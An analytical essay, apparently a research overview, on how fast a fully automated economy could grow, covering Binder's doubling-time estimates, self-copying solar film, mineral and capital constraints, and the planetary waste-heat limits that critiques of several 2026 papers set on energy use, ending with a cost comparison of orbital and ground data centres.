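Suppose an economy consists only of identical machines, some in factories and the rest in power plants. Each factory machine makes two new machines a year, using 10 megawatt-hours for each. Each power plant machine generates 20 megawatt-hours a year.

With 100 machines, the best arrangement is 50 in factories and 50 in power plants. The factories make 100 machines a year, which takes all of the 1,000 megawatt-hours the power plants supply. One hundred machines therefore produce 100 more each year, a growth rate of 1 a year. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, the rate would be 0.9.

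The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the annual growth rate. At a rate of 1 per year, the economy doubles in about eight months instead of a year, because new machines start making others immediately.

An economy with the wrong mix grows more slowly at first. With 90 machines in factories and 10 in power plants, it would have enough electricity to make only 20 machines a year. It would have to build power plants for a while before it could reach the maximum rate.

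In this example, the energy payback time is six months, because a machine in a power plant takes that long to generate the 10 megawatt-hours needed to make another machine. The economy therefore could not grow faster than 2 per year even if making machines required nothing but energy. A factory machine also takes six months to make another machine, which sets the same limit. The actual growth rate is lower because power plants and factories have to grow together.

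### Binder's estimates for the United States

Binder applied this method to American data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles from 2026. He used the government's tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, along with official figures on equipment, wear and factory use. He assumed that machines replace every worker but that no other technology improves. In his model, a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. He also assumed that a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matches a human brain, so one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers.

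The table adds his assumptions one at a time. It assumes that factories run around the clock but stop for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
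| Households consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Having to build machines to replace workers slows growth surprisingly little. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. But Binder uses an estimate of the brain's computing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst case.

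Existing techniques suit an economy with human workers. Binder therefore removed the offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and other inputs that are needed only because people do the work. **This raises the maximum growth rate with these techniques to about 1.15 a year, a doubling time of seven months, ignoring construction delays.** If construction delays are as short as in the fastest current projects, the rate is 0.88 a year.

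Older techniques could raise the growth rate further. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but requires more equipment per unit of output. Binder calculates that the growth rate possible with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots made labour nearly free, a steel mill with fifty workers and few machines would be a better choice than a more automated one. Allowing for such changes, along with better management and cheaper equipment, he puts the maximum rate between 1 and 2 a year. This range is less certain than the estimate of 1.15 because it relies largely on comparing goods made decades apart and on rough guesses about how cheaply engineers could redesign equipment.

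Delays matter more as growth gets faster. In a simple economy whose equipment produces a times its own value each year, and where new equipment takes L years to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies:

**g = a × e⁻ᵍᴸ**

With a six-month delay, the growth rate is 0.78 when a is 1.15. Doubling a to 2.3 raises the rate only to 1.24, because more capital is tied up in unfinished projects while the rest of the economy grows.

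### How long the first doubling would take

The American economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Construction, machinery and metals would make up more than 40% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with about 6% now. Binder modelled the shift across 71 sectors, keeping household consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital.

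Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after machines become able to do all the work, and double again in another two. The first doubling could take as little as 2.4 years if new equipment entered service immediately, or nearly seven if society invested 30% of its output and construction took a year. These estimates therefore don't apply to the next five years unless machines reach that point very soon.

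The time it takes total output to double depends only weakly on the size of the initial investment. In a simplified version of the model, output would double in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into automated factories, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. The difference is this small because the automated sector would grow exponentially from any starting size.

### Power as the slowest sector

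Energy production has the longest payback times of the sectors Binder lists. The table gives each sector's payback time in years, first with today's energy sources and then with solar panels replacing fossil fuels.

| Sector | Today's energy sources | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
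| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

A payback time of 1.57 years limits growth to 0.64 a year. The needs of other sectors reduce that to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 17 months. Fossil fuels temporarily allow faster growth. Binder estimates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate.

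A sector's payback time counts only how much of its own output goes into expanding it. The figure in the computing row is small because building a data centre takes little computing. That figure does not show that data centres could double in ten days, because building them also takes a great deal of other equipment, including chip factories, which have their own limits.

At these rates, reaching a petawatt would take a decade or two. A petawatt is about eight doublings above the world electricity demand the IEA expects in 2030. If the first two doublings took six years and the rest took 17 months each, reaching a petawatt would take about 15 years from full automation. This estimate assumes no extra delays and no growth in household consumption, so it is close to a minimum for present techniques.

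### A solar system designed to copy itself

Today's solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier article on the same subject, objected that this sets a minimum doubling time for any solar-powered factory. Binder accepts that logic but calculates that a different design could lower the minimum to days.

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last decades outdoors. If the power system doubled every few months, panels could wear out after a year with little loss, because old ones would always be a small share of the total. Binder's panel is a plastic film, about 100 grams per square metre, that machines unroll on the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, generate the electricity, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries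 that store energy by turning iron ore into iron supply power at night, and aluminium cables carry the electricity to users.

| Distance to users, with storage | Payback with today's materials processing | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

The thermodynamic minimum is the least energy chemically required to make the materials. Today's best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice that, so the short payback times come mainly from using less material.

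For the 1,000-kilometre system, a payback of 10.4 days limits growth to about 35 a year. This ignores the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries. In a slow economy that energy hardly matters, because a factory spreads it over decades of production. In a fast one, most factories are nearly new and have produced little, so each panel has to carry a larger share. Binder estimated this share for 36 industrial processes and obtained, with g as growth per day:

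**1 = g × (10.4 + 154g)**

Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. Adding the time it takes to process materials and build factories lowers the limit to 16 a year, which means a doubling time of 16 days. For versions of the system without storage or long cables, the doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days.

The figures depend on rough estimates by an AI model, Claude, of each plant's size and construction time. They also assume that the battery's catalyst lasts a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in commercial production at scale. Binder also ran the calculation with factories as capital-intensive as today's and got a doubling time of 32 days, before delays. A doubling time of weeks would therefore probably still hold if there were errors in the plant estimates, but not if the panels or batteries failed.

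Speeding up the power system would speed up the whole economy by much less. In Binder's model, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other equipment then limit growth. Doubling the economy in weeks would require similar redesigns throughout industry.

### When minerals run short

Solar film uses little material per watt, but the total is large. Binder compared the amounts his design needs with known reserves, the deposits that companies can mine profitably now. The last column shows reserves divided by the amount needed per watt.

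| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1 petawatt (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Build-out that would use up reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 or less | about 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | about 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 | about 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | about 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | about 1.1 petawatts |

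Supplies of caesium, iodine, tin and nickel would not limit the first terawatt. Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would run short at three or more times humanity's present energy use. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher price, and designs without caesium should be possible. Tin and nickel would become scarce around half a petawatt, although the world has at least 350 million tonnes of nickel, including deposits that are not yet profitable to mine.

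Binder expects copper to run short only once solar film covers most of the Earth's land. That much film would supply about 6 petawatts and need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, which is five times present reserves and close to estimates that include undiscovered deposits. Shortages would probably start earlier than he expects, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger.

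The amounts also cover building the system only once. Film that lasts a year would need replacing every year, so once growth slowed, the owners would have to recycle nearly all the material or switch to durable panels.

Mining costs matter less for the economy as a whole. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have a small effect. Miners would have to dig poorer ores, as they have done with copper, whose average grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that the extra equipment this requires would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

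### How fast growth raises the cost of hardware

An economy that doubles every few months would produce cheap machines, but owning one would be expensive. Every machine an investor buys could have been a different machine that was already making more machines. The return the investor gives up is therefore about equal to the growth rate. Binder uses the standard formula for what it costs to hold equipment:

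**yearly rental charge = purchase price × (yearly return + yearly depreciation)**

Suppose AI hardware loses 20% of its value a year. The annual charge for using it, which is depreciation plus the return on capital, rises from 25% of the purchase price at a 5% return to 120% at a 100% return, almost five times as much. The charge rises by a larger factor for longer-lived assets, because depreciation is a smaller part of it.

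| Asset | Depreciation per year | Charge at a 5% return | Charge at a 100% return | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware | 20% | 25% | 120% | 4.8-fold |
| Solar farm lasting 25 years | 4% | 9% | 104% | 12-fold |
| Building | 3% | 8% | 103% | 13-fold |
| Solar film lasting one year | 100% | 105% | 200% | 1.9-fold |

If the economy doubled every year, the annual capital charge on the $25.6 billion of hardware in the one-gigawatt example would be $31 billion instead of $6.4 billion. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, lower prices would take about four years to make up the difference. Electricity from conventional solar farms with 16 hours of batteries would cost $800–1,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $97 at a 7% return. Automation might cut purchase prices enough to more than offset these increases, since it removes wages and may bring more competition, but forecasts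 that apply today's capital charges to such an economy will make computing look several times too cheap.

High returns on investment would also favor equipment that pays off quickly. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine's later output would add almost nothing to what a buyer would pay for it. Builders would choose less durable equipment and run it hard. They would also have less reason to save energy by running chips slowly, as reversible computing requires, unless energy costs rose even faster than hardware costs.

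### Three stages of industrial growth

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar initial growth rate by a simpler method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They then considered how growth might speed up, dividing the process into three stages.

Before robots are good enough to replace human workers, AI could tell people how to work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. The estimate for firms assumes that AI could make the average company as productive as the best, although some of the gap between them comes from better equipment.

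**Fully autonomous robot factories.** American manufacturers add about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of equipment and buildings, which suggests that robot factories could double in about two years. Running them day and night under better management might shorten this to a year or less. Another estimate uses the price of robots. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure of six months. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a robot's price assumes that factories spread their costs over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, new factories would have to recover those costs in one year, which would make that part of the price ten times higher. After adjusting for this and for savings on human labour, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year.

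Small machines can build things faster than large ones, so the last stage would use nanotechnology, meaning machines that work at the scale of atoms. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take these rates as a guide to how fast complex machines might eventually reproduce.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the calculation based on manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar's work is also a rough research note, and they say they are less confident in its methods than usual.

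Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to forecast the transition between stages. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three, and the first doubling lasted a year, then the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings followed. Physical limits would end this sooner, but the example shows how sensitive the result is to the learning rate. Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data on robots, so they took the rate from other industries, none of which has grown nearly as much as they expect robot production to grow.

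### Old data and complicated chips

Binder's tables take years to compile and date from 2017, before the AI boom. Their age matters little for steel or cement but more for semiconductors, because chip factories keep getting more expensive. The government reports equipment for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder had to give each detailed industry the average of its group. A leading-edge chip factory therefore appears to need about as much capital per dollar of output as other electronics factories. He found similar growth rates for other wealthy countries, but that check uses even broader categories, so it could not reveal a problem specific to chips.

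Binder accepts that chips, robots and vehicles could hold back growth more than energy does. Their supply chains are longer, and he finds them harder to analyse from physical principles. He puts the time needed to make an advanced wafer at 90 days. An economy that doubled every 16 days would become almost 50 times larger in that time, and nearly four times larger even if production were cut to 30 days. Computing could hardly keep pace with the solar film unless chipmaking changed completely.

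Annual doubling is easier to reconcile with present chipmaking, but it is still far faster than current plans. ASML's planned increase of 30% a year in lithography machines is a continuous growth rate of 0.26 per year. Automation would remove the shortage of trained workers, but it would not by itself make a monopolist willing to expand faster or speed up mirror polishing.

Evidence on robots is more favourable. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the world's supply of precision gears would allow about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5–10 million a year by the end of 2030. They looked at wartime production and factory construction times, and assumed that people would still run everything. Binder's model has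 more than 20 million robots in total after about four years, which is fast but of the same order of magnitude.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

All these growth rates depend on whether machines can do every necessary job. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra argues that AI systems able to sustain themselves without people are nearly imminent, while Lee thinks they may never arrive. Much of their disagreement is about what robots can do and about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Chip factories depend heavily on such knowledge.

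When production needs every task, the slowest ones, such as a few still done by people, hold back total output however good machines become at the others. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their baseline, output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060, although growth eventually explodes. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it assumes a pace of automation based on history, which would be too slow if AI learned most jobs within a few years.

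Binder replies that workers freed by automation could do the tasks that still need people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This argument works for the first four doublings, but reaching a petawatt of electricity would take about eight. Before then, production would have to stop relying on people for those tasks, or people would have to become much more productive at them.

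Binder's calculation is therefore consistent with the slower forecasts, because it assumes full automation, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly automation will spread. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The comment applies to all the growth rates above.

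### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid or slow the build-out. Binder doubts that they could stop it, because factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubled annually would have four times the output of its rivals. This argument is more convincing for steel and robots than for computing. So few companies make advanced chips that a small group of governments could restrict computing for years, as they already do in China, even if they could not prevent industrial growth elsewhere.

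It is also unclear who would want so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, enough to use up the first three or four doublings. Beyond that, demand would have to come from something with no obvious limit, such as an arms race or computing.

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only 0.5% of output, because it builds just enough of them to replace human workers. Any additional computing counts as consumption and slows growth. Someone who wanted as much computing as possible by a distant date would do best to build mines, power plants and machinery first and switch to data centres near the end. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, leaving the other half for people and data centres. But a petawatt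 of computing would need buyers who valued it more than anything else those factories could make.

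## Waste heat and other planetary limits

Even if robot factories could build enough computers to draw a petawatt, the Earth would still have to get rid of the heat. A computer stores almost none of the energy it uses, whereas a motor can leave some in a load it has lifted. Current warms the wires and transistors, and cooling equipment moves that heat into the air or water outside. Light in optical fibres carries a little energy away, but it turns into heat at the far end. Every joule that better chips draw also ends up as heat.

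Pipes and cool water can carry heat away from a data centre, or even from a city of computers, but they only move it elsewhere on Earth. Because space is a vacuum, heat can leave the planet only as infrared radiation, and the surface has to get warmer to radiate more.

### The planet's heat balance

A surface radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this law to balance the heat a planet gains against the heat it loses:

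**S/4 × (1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴**

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing S by four averages it over the whole globe, including the night side. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3 for the Earth. Q is the heat that technology adds per square metre, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. τ accounts for the greenhouse effect, which keeps some of the surface's radiation from escaping.

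Without Q, the Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre. At its average temperature of about 288 kelvin (15°C), the surface radiates 390, so τ is 0.61. Because of the fourth power, a 1% rise in temperature increases radiation by about 4%. For small amounts of added heat, this gives:

**warming ≈ (288 ÷ 4) × (Q ÷ 238) ≈ 0.3°C for each watt per square metre**

The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so a petawatt of new heat adds about 2 watts per square metre, which warms the surface by 0.6°C. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere changes the heat balance by about 3.9 watts per square metre, roughly twice as much.

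The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula keeps the albedo and the atmosphere fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. With these feedbacks, climate scientists' central estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 3°C, which suggests about 1.5°C for a petawatt of waste heat. *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, 2018) put waste heat into several climate models and found that a tenfold increase from today's level would add 0.1–0.2°C. Scaled up to a petawatt, that is 0.6–1.3°C.

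| Source of new heat | Watts per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing in 2026 (30 gigawatts) | 0.00006 | under 0.0001°C |
| 1 terawatt | 0.002 | about 0.001°C |
| All human energy use (20 terawatts) | 0.04 | 0.01–0.03°C |
| 1 petawatt | 2 | 0.6–1.5°C |
| 10 petawatts | 20 | 6°C or more |

Greenhouse gases and other human influences now add about 2.7 watts per square metre of heating, according to Balbi and Lingam, nearly 70 times as much as waste heat. Waste heat therefore sets no global limit on the first terawatt of computing.

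Waste heat affects regional climates sooner than the global climate, because people use energy in small parts of the globe. It averaged 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide in 2005, but 0.39 in the continental United States and 0.68 in western Europe, according to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR. In the climate model used for a heatwave study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *Anthropogenic heat release due to energy consumption* (2023), this heat raises Europe's average summer temperature by 0.26°C. A terawatt of computing spread across the continental United States would add about 0.12 watts per square metre there, not counting the heat from its power plants.

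### New heat and redirected sunlight

The heat that a watt of electricity adds to the planet depends on its source. Fossil and nuclear fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, and most power plants convert at most half of it to electricity and lose the rest as heat. Power beamed down from space also adds heat that the planet would not otherwise receive. The energy in wind and flowing water would have become heat anyway, so using it adds almost none.

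Solar panels on the ground add heat only if they absorb more sunlight than the surface they cover:

**heat added per watt of electricity = (share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency**

The table assumes panels that reflect 10% of sunlight and turn 20% into electricity.

| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, one-third efficient | 3 watts |
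| Gas plant, half efficient | 2 watts |
| Power beamed from space | 1 watt or more |
| Panels on bright desert that reflects 30% | 1 watt |
| Panels on darker land that reflects 15% | 0.25 watts |
| Wind and hydroelectric power | almost none |

The formula somewhat overstates the effect of panels, because air and clouds stop some of the light that bright ground reflects. Even so, desert solar power could add nearly as much heat as power from space. Owners could offset much of this heating by brightening the bare land between rows of panels. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects existing heat, but this is true only where panels don't darken the ground. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) overstates the problem by dismissing carbon-free energy as a "temporary palliative" on the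 grounds that any expansion would heat the atmosphere, which applies to nuclear power but not to wind.

For fossil fuels, carbon dioxide is a much tighter limit than waste heat. Skeptical Science's *Is waste heat from industrial activity the reason the planet is warming?* cites an estimate that heat from burning fuel causes 1.71% of warming. A terawatt of gas power would emit about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 9% of today's emissions from fossil fuels and industry. Within about two years, those emissions would cause more warming than the plants' direct heat ever would, and the carbon dioxide would keep accumulating.

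### Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling point

The most dramatic forecast of a heat limit comes from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. If energy use grows exponentially at a rate r, the time left is:

**years to the limit = k ÷ r, where k = ln(power at the limit ÷ power today)**

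One paper's model starts from all human energy use, about 20 terawatts. This could grow about 22,000-fold, to some 430 petawatts, before waste heat boiled the oceans. That would take 1,000 years at 1% annual growth and 333 years at 3%. At 15%, the paper's figure for the recent growth of data centres' electricity use, it would take 67 years, so the oceans would boil in the early 2090s. In the model, the deuterium in seawater, a fuel for fusion, would last about 147 years at the same growth rate, so heat would limit growth long before fuel ran out.

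The 67-year figure assumes that all energy use grows at the data centres' rate. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity at only 1.5% in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. According to the IEA, data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025. If their power use grew 15% a year from that level, it would reach the same limit in 106 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also leave out the greenhouse effect, so their starting temperature is about 255 kelvin instead of 288. With Balbi and Lingam's formula, about 220 petawatts would be enough to boil water. This halves the limit but brings the date forward by less than five years, because anything growing at 15% a year doubles in about that time.

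### A tolerable climate as the limit

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, notes that people would want to stop long before the oceans boiled, and calls 67 years an upper bound. Balbi and Lingam use two lower thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42°C of warming, the upper atmosphere could become so moist that the planet gradually loses its water to space.

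The table compares Nachtrieb and Smith's limit with warming of 1°C and 6°C, using the simple formula without feedbacks. Warming of 1°C would take about 1.7 petawatts of new heat, and 6°C would take about 10 petawatts.

| What grows, and how fast | Years to boiling | Years to 6°C | Years to 1°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use, 1% a year | 1,000 | 625 | 444 |
| All energy use, 3% a year | 333 | 208 | 148 |
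| All energy use, 15% a year | 67 | 42 | 30 |
| Data centres alone, 15% a year | 106 | 81 | 69 |

**If data centres alone grow at 15% a year, their heat will warm the Earth by 1°C in about 2094, close to the date Nachtrieb and Smith give for the oceans boiling.** The dates are close because Nachtrieb and Smith's unrealistic starting point and extreme limit nearly cancel out. The blog post is therefore right that the climate would become intolerable before the oceans boiled, but wrong to treat 67 years as an upper bound.

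Even 1°C of warming from waste heat may be too much. Greenhouse gases have already caused most of the warming that governments agreed to accept, so a society that wanted to keep the climate stable might allow only a few tenths of a degree from waste heat. If it allowed 0.3°C, including warming from climate feedbacks, the limit on energy use would be about 200 terawatts, ten times present use.

### The 6.5-year countdown

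Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, put the danger much closer. They warn that the Earth will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years, and that unchecked growth of AI could shorten this to four or five. The countdown comes from one line of arithmetic:

**0.3°C × (4.76 × 10²³ joules per °C) ÷ (2.19 × 10²² joules per year) = 6.5 years**

Zhu and Zhu's 0.3°C is the warming left before temperatures reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, so they assume about 1.2°C of warming so far. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity had caused 1.37°C by 2025. That leaves 0.13°C, for which the same calculation would give less than three years.

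The second number is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the climate system by one degree. Zhu and Zhu attribute it mainly to the ocean's upper mixed layer, but their value is enough to warm the top 320 metres of the ocean by one degree, and the mixed layer is usually much shallower than that. This value and their figure for yearly heating together imply warming of 0.46°C per decade. Forster and colleagues find that human-induced warming is currently 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2–0.4°C.

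The last number, the yearly heating, is the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates. Zhu and Zhu use 1.36 watts per square metre, while Forster and colleagues give an average of 1.12 for 2013–2025. Zhu and Zhu hold the imbalance constant, although it has more than doubled in recent decades. They call it "un-emitted waste heat", which is misleading because most of it is solar energy that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. All human energy use equals about 3% of the imbalance, and AI's 30 gigawatts equal about 0.004%.

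Zhu and Zhu treat 1.5°C of warming as the point where ecosystems begin to collapse irreversibly. Risks rise with temperature, and some changes may be irreversible, but 1.5°C is a policy target, not a known threshold for collapse. Average warming in 2024 was 1.51°C. A single year doesn't count as crossing the long-term threshold, but it shows that ecosystems don't collapse as soon as warming reaches 1.5°C.

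Zhu and Zhu's countdown to 1.5°C is, if anything, too long. The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* gives about four years. The errors in Zhu and Zhu's inputs partly cancel, so their date is plausible for ordinary climate change.

Zhu and Zhu's claim about AI fails. If AI's power use doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would release about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules over 6.5 years, which would bring their threshold forward by two days. To shorten the countdown to five years, waste heat alone would have to average about 210 terawatts, ten times humanity's total power use. Zhu and Zhu themselves call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Over so short a period, emissions from the power plants that supply AI matter far more than the heat from its chips.

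### Physical limits and explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They judge it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would stop AI from making the world economy grow by more than 30% a year this century.

They argue that the limits are too far away. Humanity uses only about 0.01% of the energy in the sunlight reaching the Earth. They estimate that physics would allow 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on the planet, enough to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers if each needs as much computation as they estimate the brain does. Even if each worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, they think the workforce could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

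This calculation leaves out waste heat, which removes most of that room for growth. A thousandfold increase would bring energy use to 20 petawatts. If all of that were new heat, the Earth would warm by about 11°C before feedbacks. A 10,000-fold increase would warm it by about 79°C, almost to the boiling point in Nachtrieb and Smith. Ground-based solar power would not help much, because generating 20 petawatts of electricity with 20% efficient panels would take more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

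The figure of 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year also depends on technology well beyond today's. Chips operating at the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit for 4-bit arithmetic would draw 67 petawatts to do that much computation, warming the Earth by more than 30°C. Keeping the warming to 1°C would require chips about 40 times as efficient.

These corrections affect Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers more than their conclusion about growth. Warming of 1°C allows energy use to rise about 85-fold, or about 33-fold with feedbacks. An increase of that size would take 13 to 17 years if energy use grew in step with an economy expanding by 30% a year. A heat limit therefore allows a period of explosive growth, but not a century of it. Elsewhere in the paper, they derive a similar limit from land, of which people have built on only about 1%, and conclude that growth could still be explosive if full automation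 took 20 years or less.

### What moves the date

The forecasts disagree mostly because they use different growth rates. The table starts with the assumptions that data centres draw 55 gigawatts, that their power use grows by 15% a year, and that each watt they use adds one watt of new heat. It then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Years until the limit |
|---|---|
| None (limit of 1°C, no feedbacks) | 69 |
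| Power use grows 3% a year | 345 |
| Power use grows 1.8-fold a year | 18 |
| Gas or nuclear plants that are half efficient | 64 |
| Solar panels on darker land | 78 |
| Climate feedbacks included | 63 |
| Limit of 6°C | 81 |
| Same computation with a hundredth of the energy | 100 |

Computing power has recently grown 2.5-fold a year while efficiency has improved by 40% a year, so energy use grows roughly 1.8-fold a year. At that pace, waste heat would become a serious problem in the 2040s. But supplies of chips and electricity are unlikely to grow that fast for 18 years unless machines take over building factories and power plants.

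An earlier forecast shows the danger of extrapolating from a period of fast growth. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, calculated that if energy use kept growing at its current rate, implied to be about 5% a year, the heat humans produce would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Energy use has since grown by only about 2% a year, and at that rate it would take about four more centuries to reach that point.

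Nachtrieb and Smith write that efficiency "cannot bypass" the limit. This is true of power use, but more efficient chips can do more computation with the same power. With a fixed allowance of 1.7 petawatts, today's chips could do about 57,000 times as much computing as the world's AI did in 2026. Chips at the central estimate of the CMOS limit could multiply that by another 1,200 at the same 8-bit precision. Efficiency would fail to limit the heat only if cheaper computation led users to buy so much more that power use kept growing. That has happened up to now, but a tax or cap on heat could change it.

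Reflecting or blocking more sunlight could also offset the warming from waste heat. Balbi and Lingam mention doing this with particles in the atmosphere or shades in space. To offset a petawatt of new heat, Earth would have to reflect about 30.6% of sunlight instead of 30%. That is a small change in the planet's heat balance, but it would take a very large engineering project, affect regional climates unevenly and leave less light for solar panels. The extra reflection would have to continue for as long as the computers ran, unless they were moved off the planet.

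## Computing in orbit and around the Sun

A computer in orbit radiates its heat directly into space, so it barely warms the Earth, and in the right orbit its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. These advantages would matter most if we built more computers than the Earth could support. Several companies hope to put computers in orbit much sooner, because satellites don't need a grid connection. Over the next decade, launch prices will largely determine whether that makes sense. A machine that used the Sun's whole output would be limited by matter, cooling area and the speed of light, and prices would matter very little.

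### Comparing a ground site with an orbital one

Forethought's May 2026 model compares a gigawatt of computing on the ground with a gigawatt on satellites. The satellites fly in a dawn-dusk orbit, which stays above the line between day and night.

| Item | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $25.6 billion | $25.6 billion |
| Power | Grid connection or private plant | Solar panels |
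| Cooling | Chillers, pumps and fans | Radiator panels |
| Housing | Land, building and permits | Satellite body and launch |
| Running costs | Electricity, staff, upkeep and taxes | Almost none |
| Failed hardware | Technicians replace it | The owner launches more satellites |

The next table gives the totals over five years.

| Scenario | Total | Everything except chips | Compared with the grid |
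|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion | n/a |
| Ground, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion | −2% |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion | +28% |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion | −7% |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion | −19% |

Cheaper launches account for only part of the difference between the orbital scenarios. The $100 scenario also assumes equipment 17% lighter than on the ground, and the $50 scenario assumes equipment 54% lighter.

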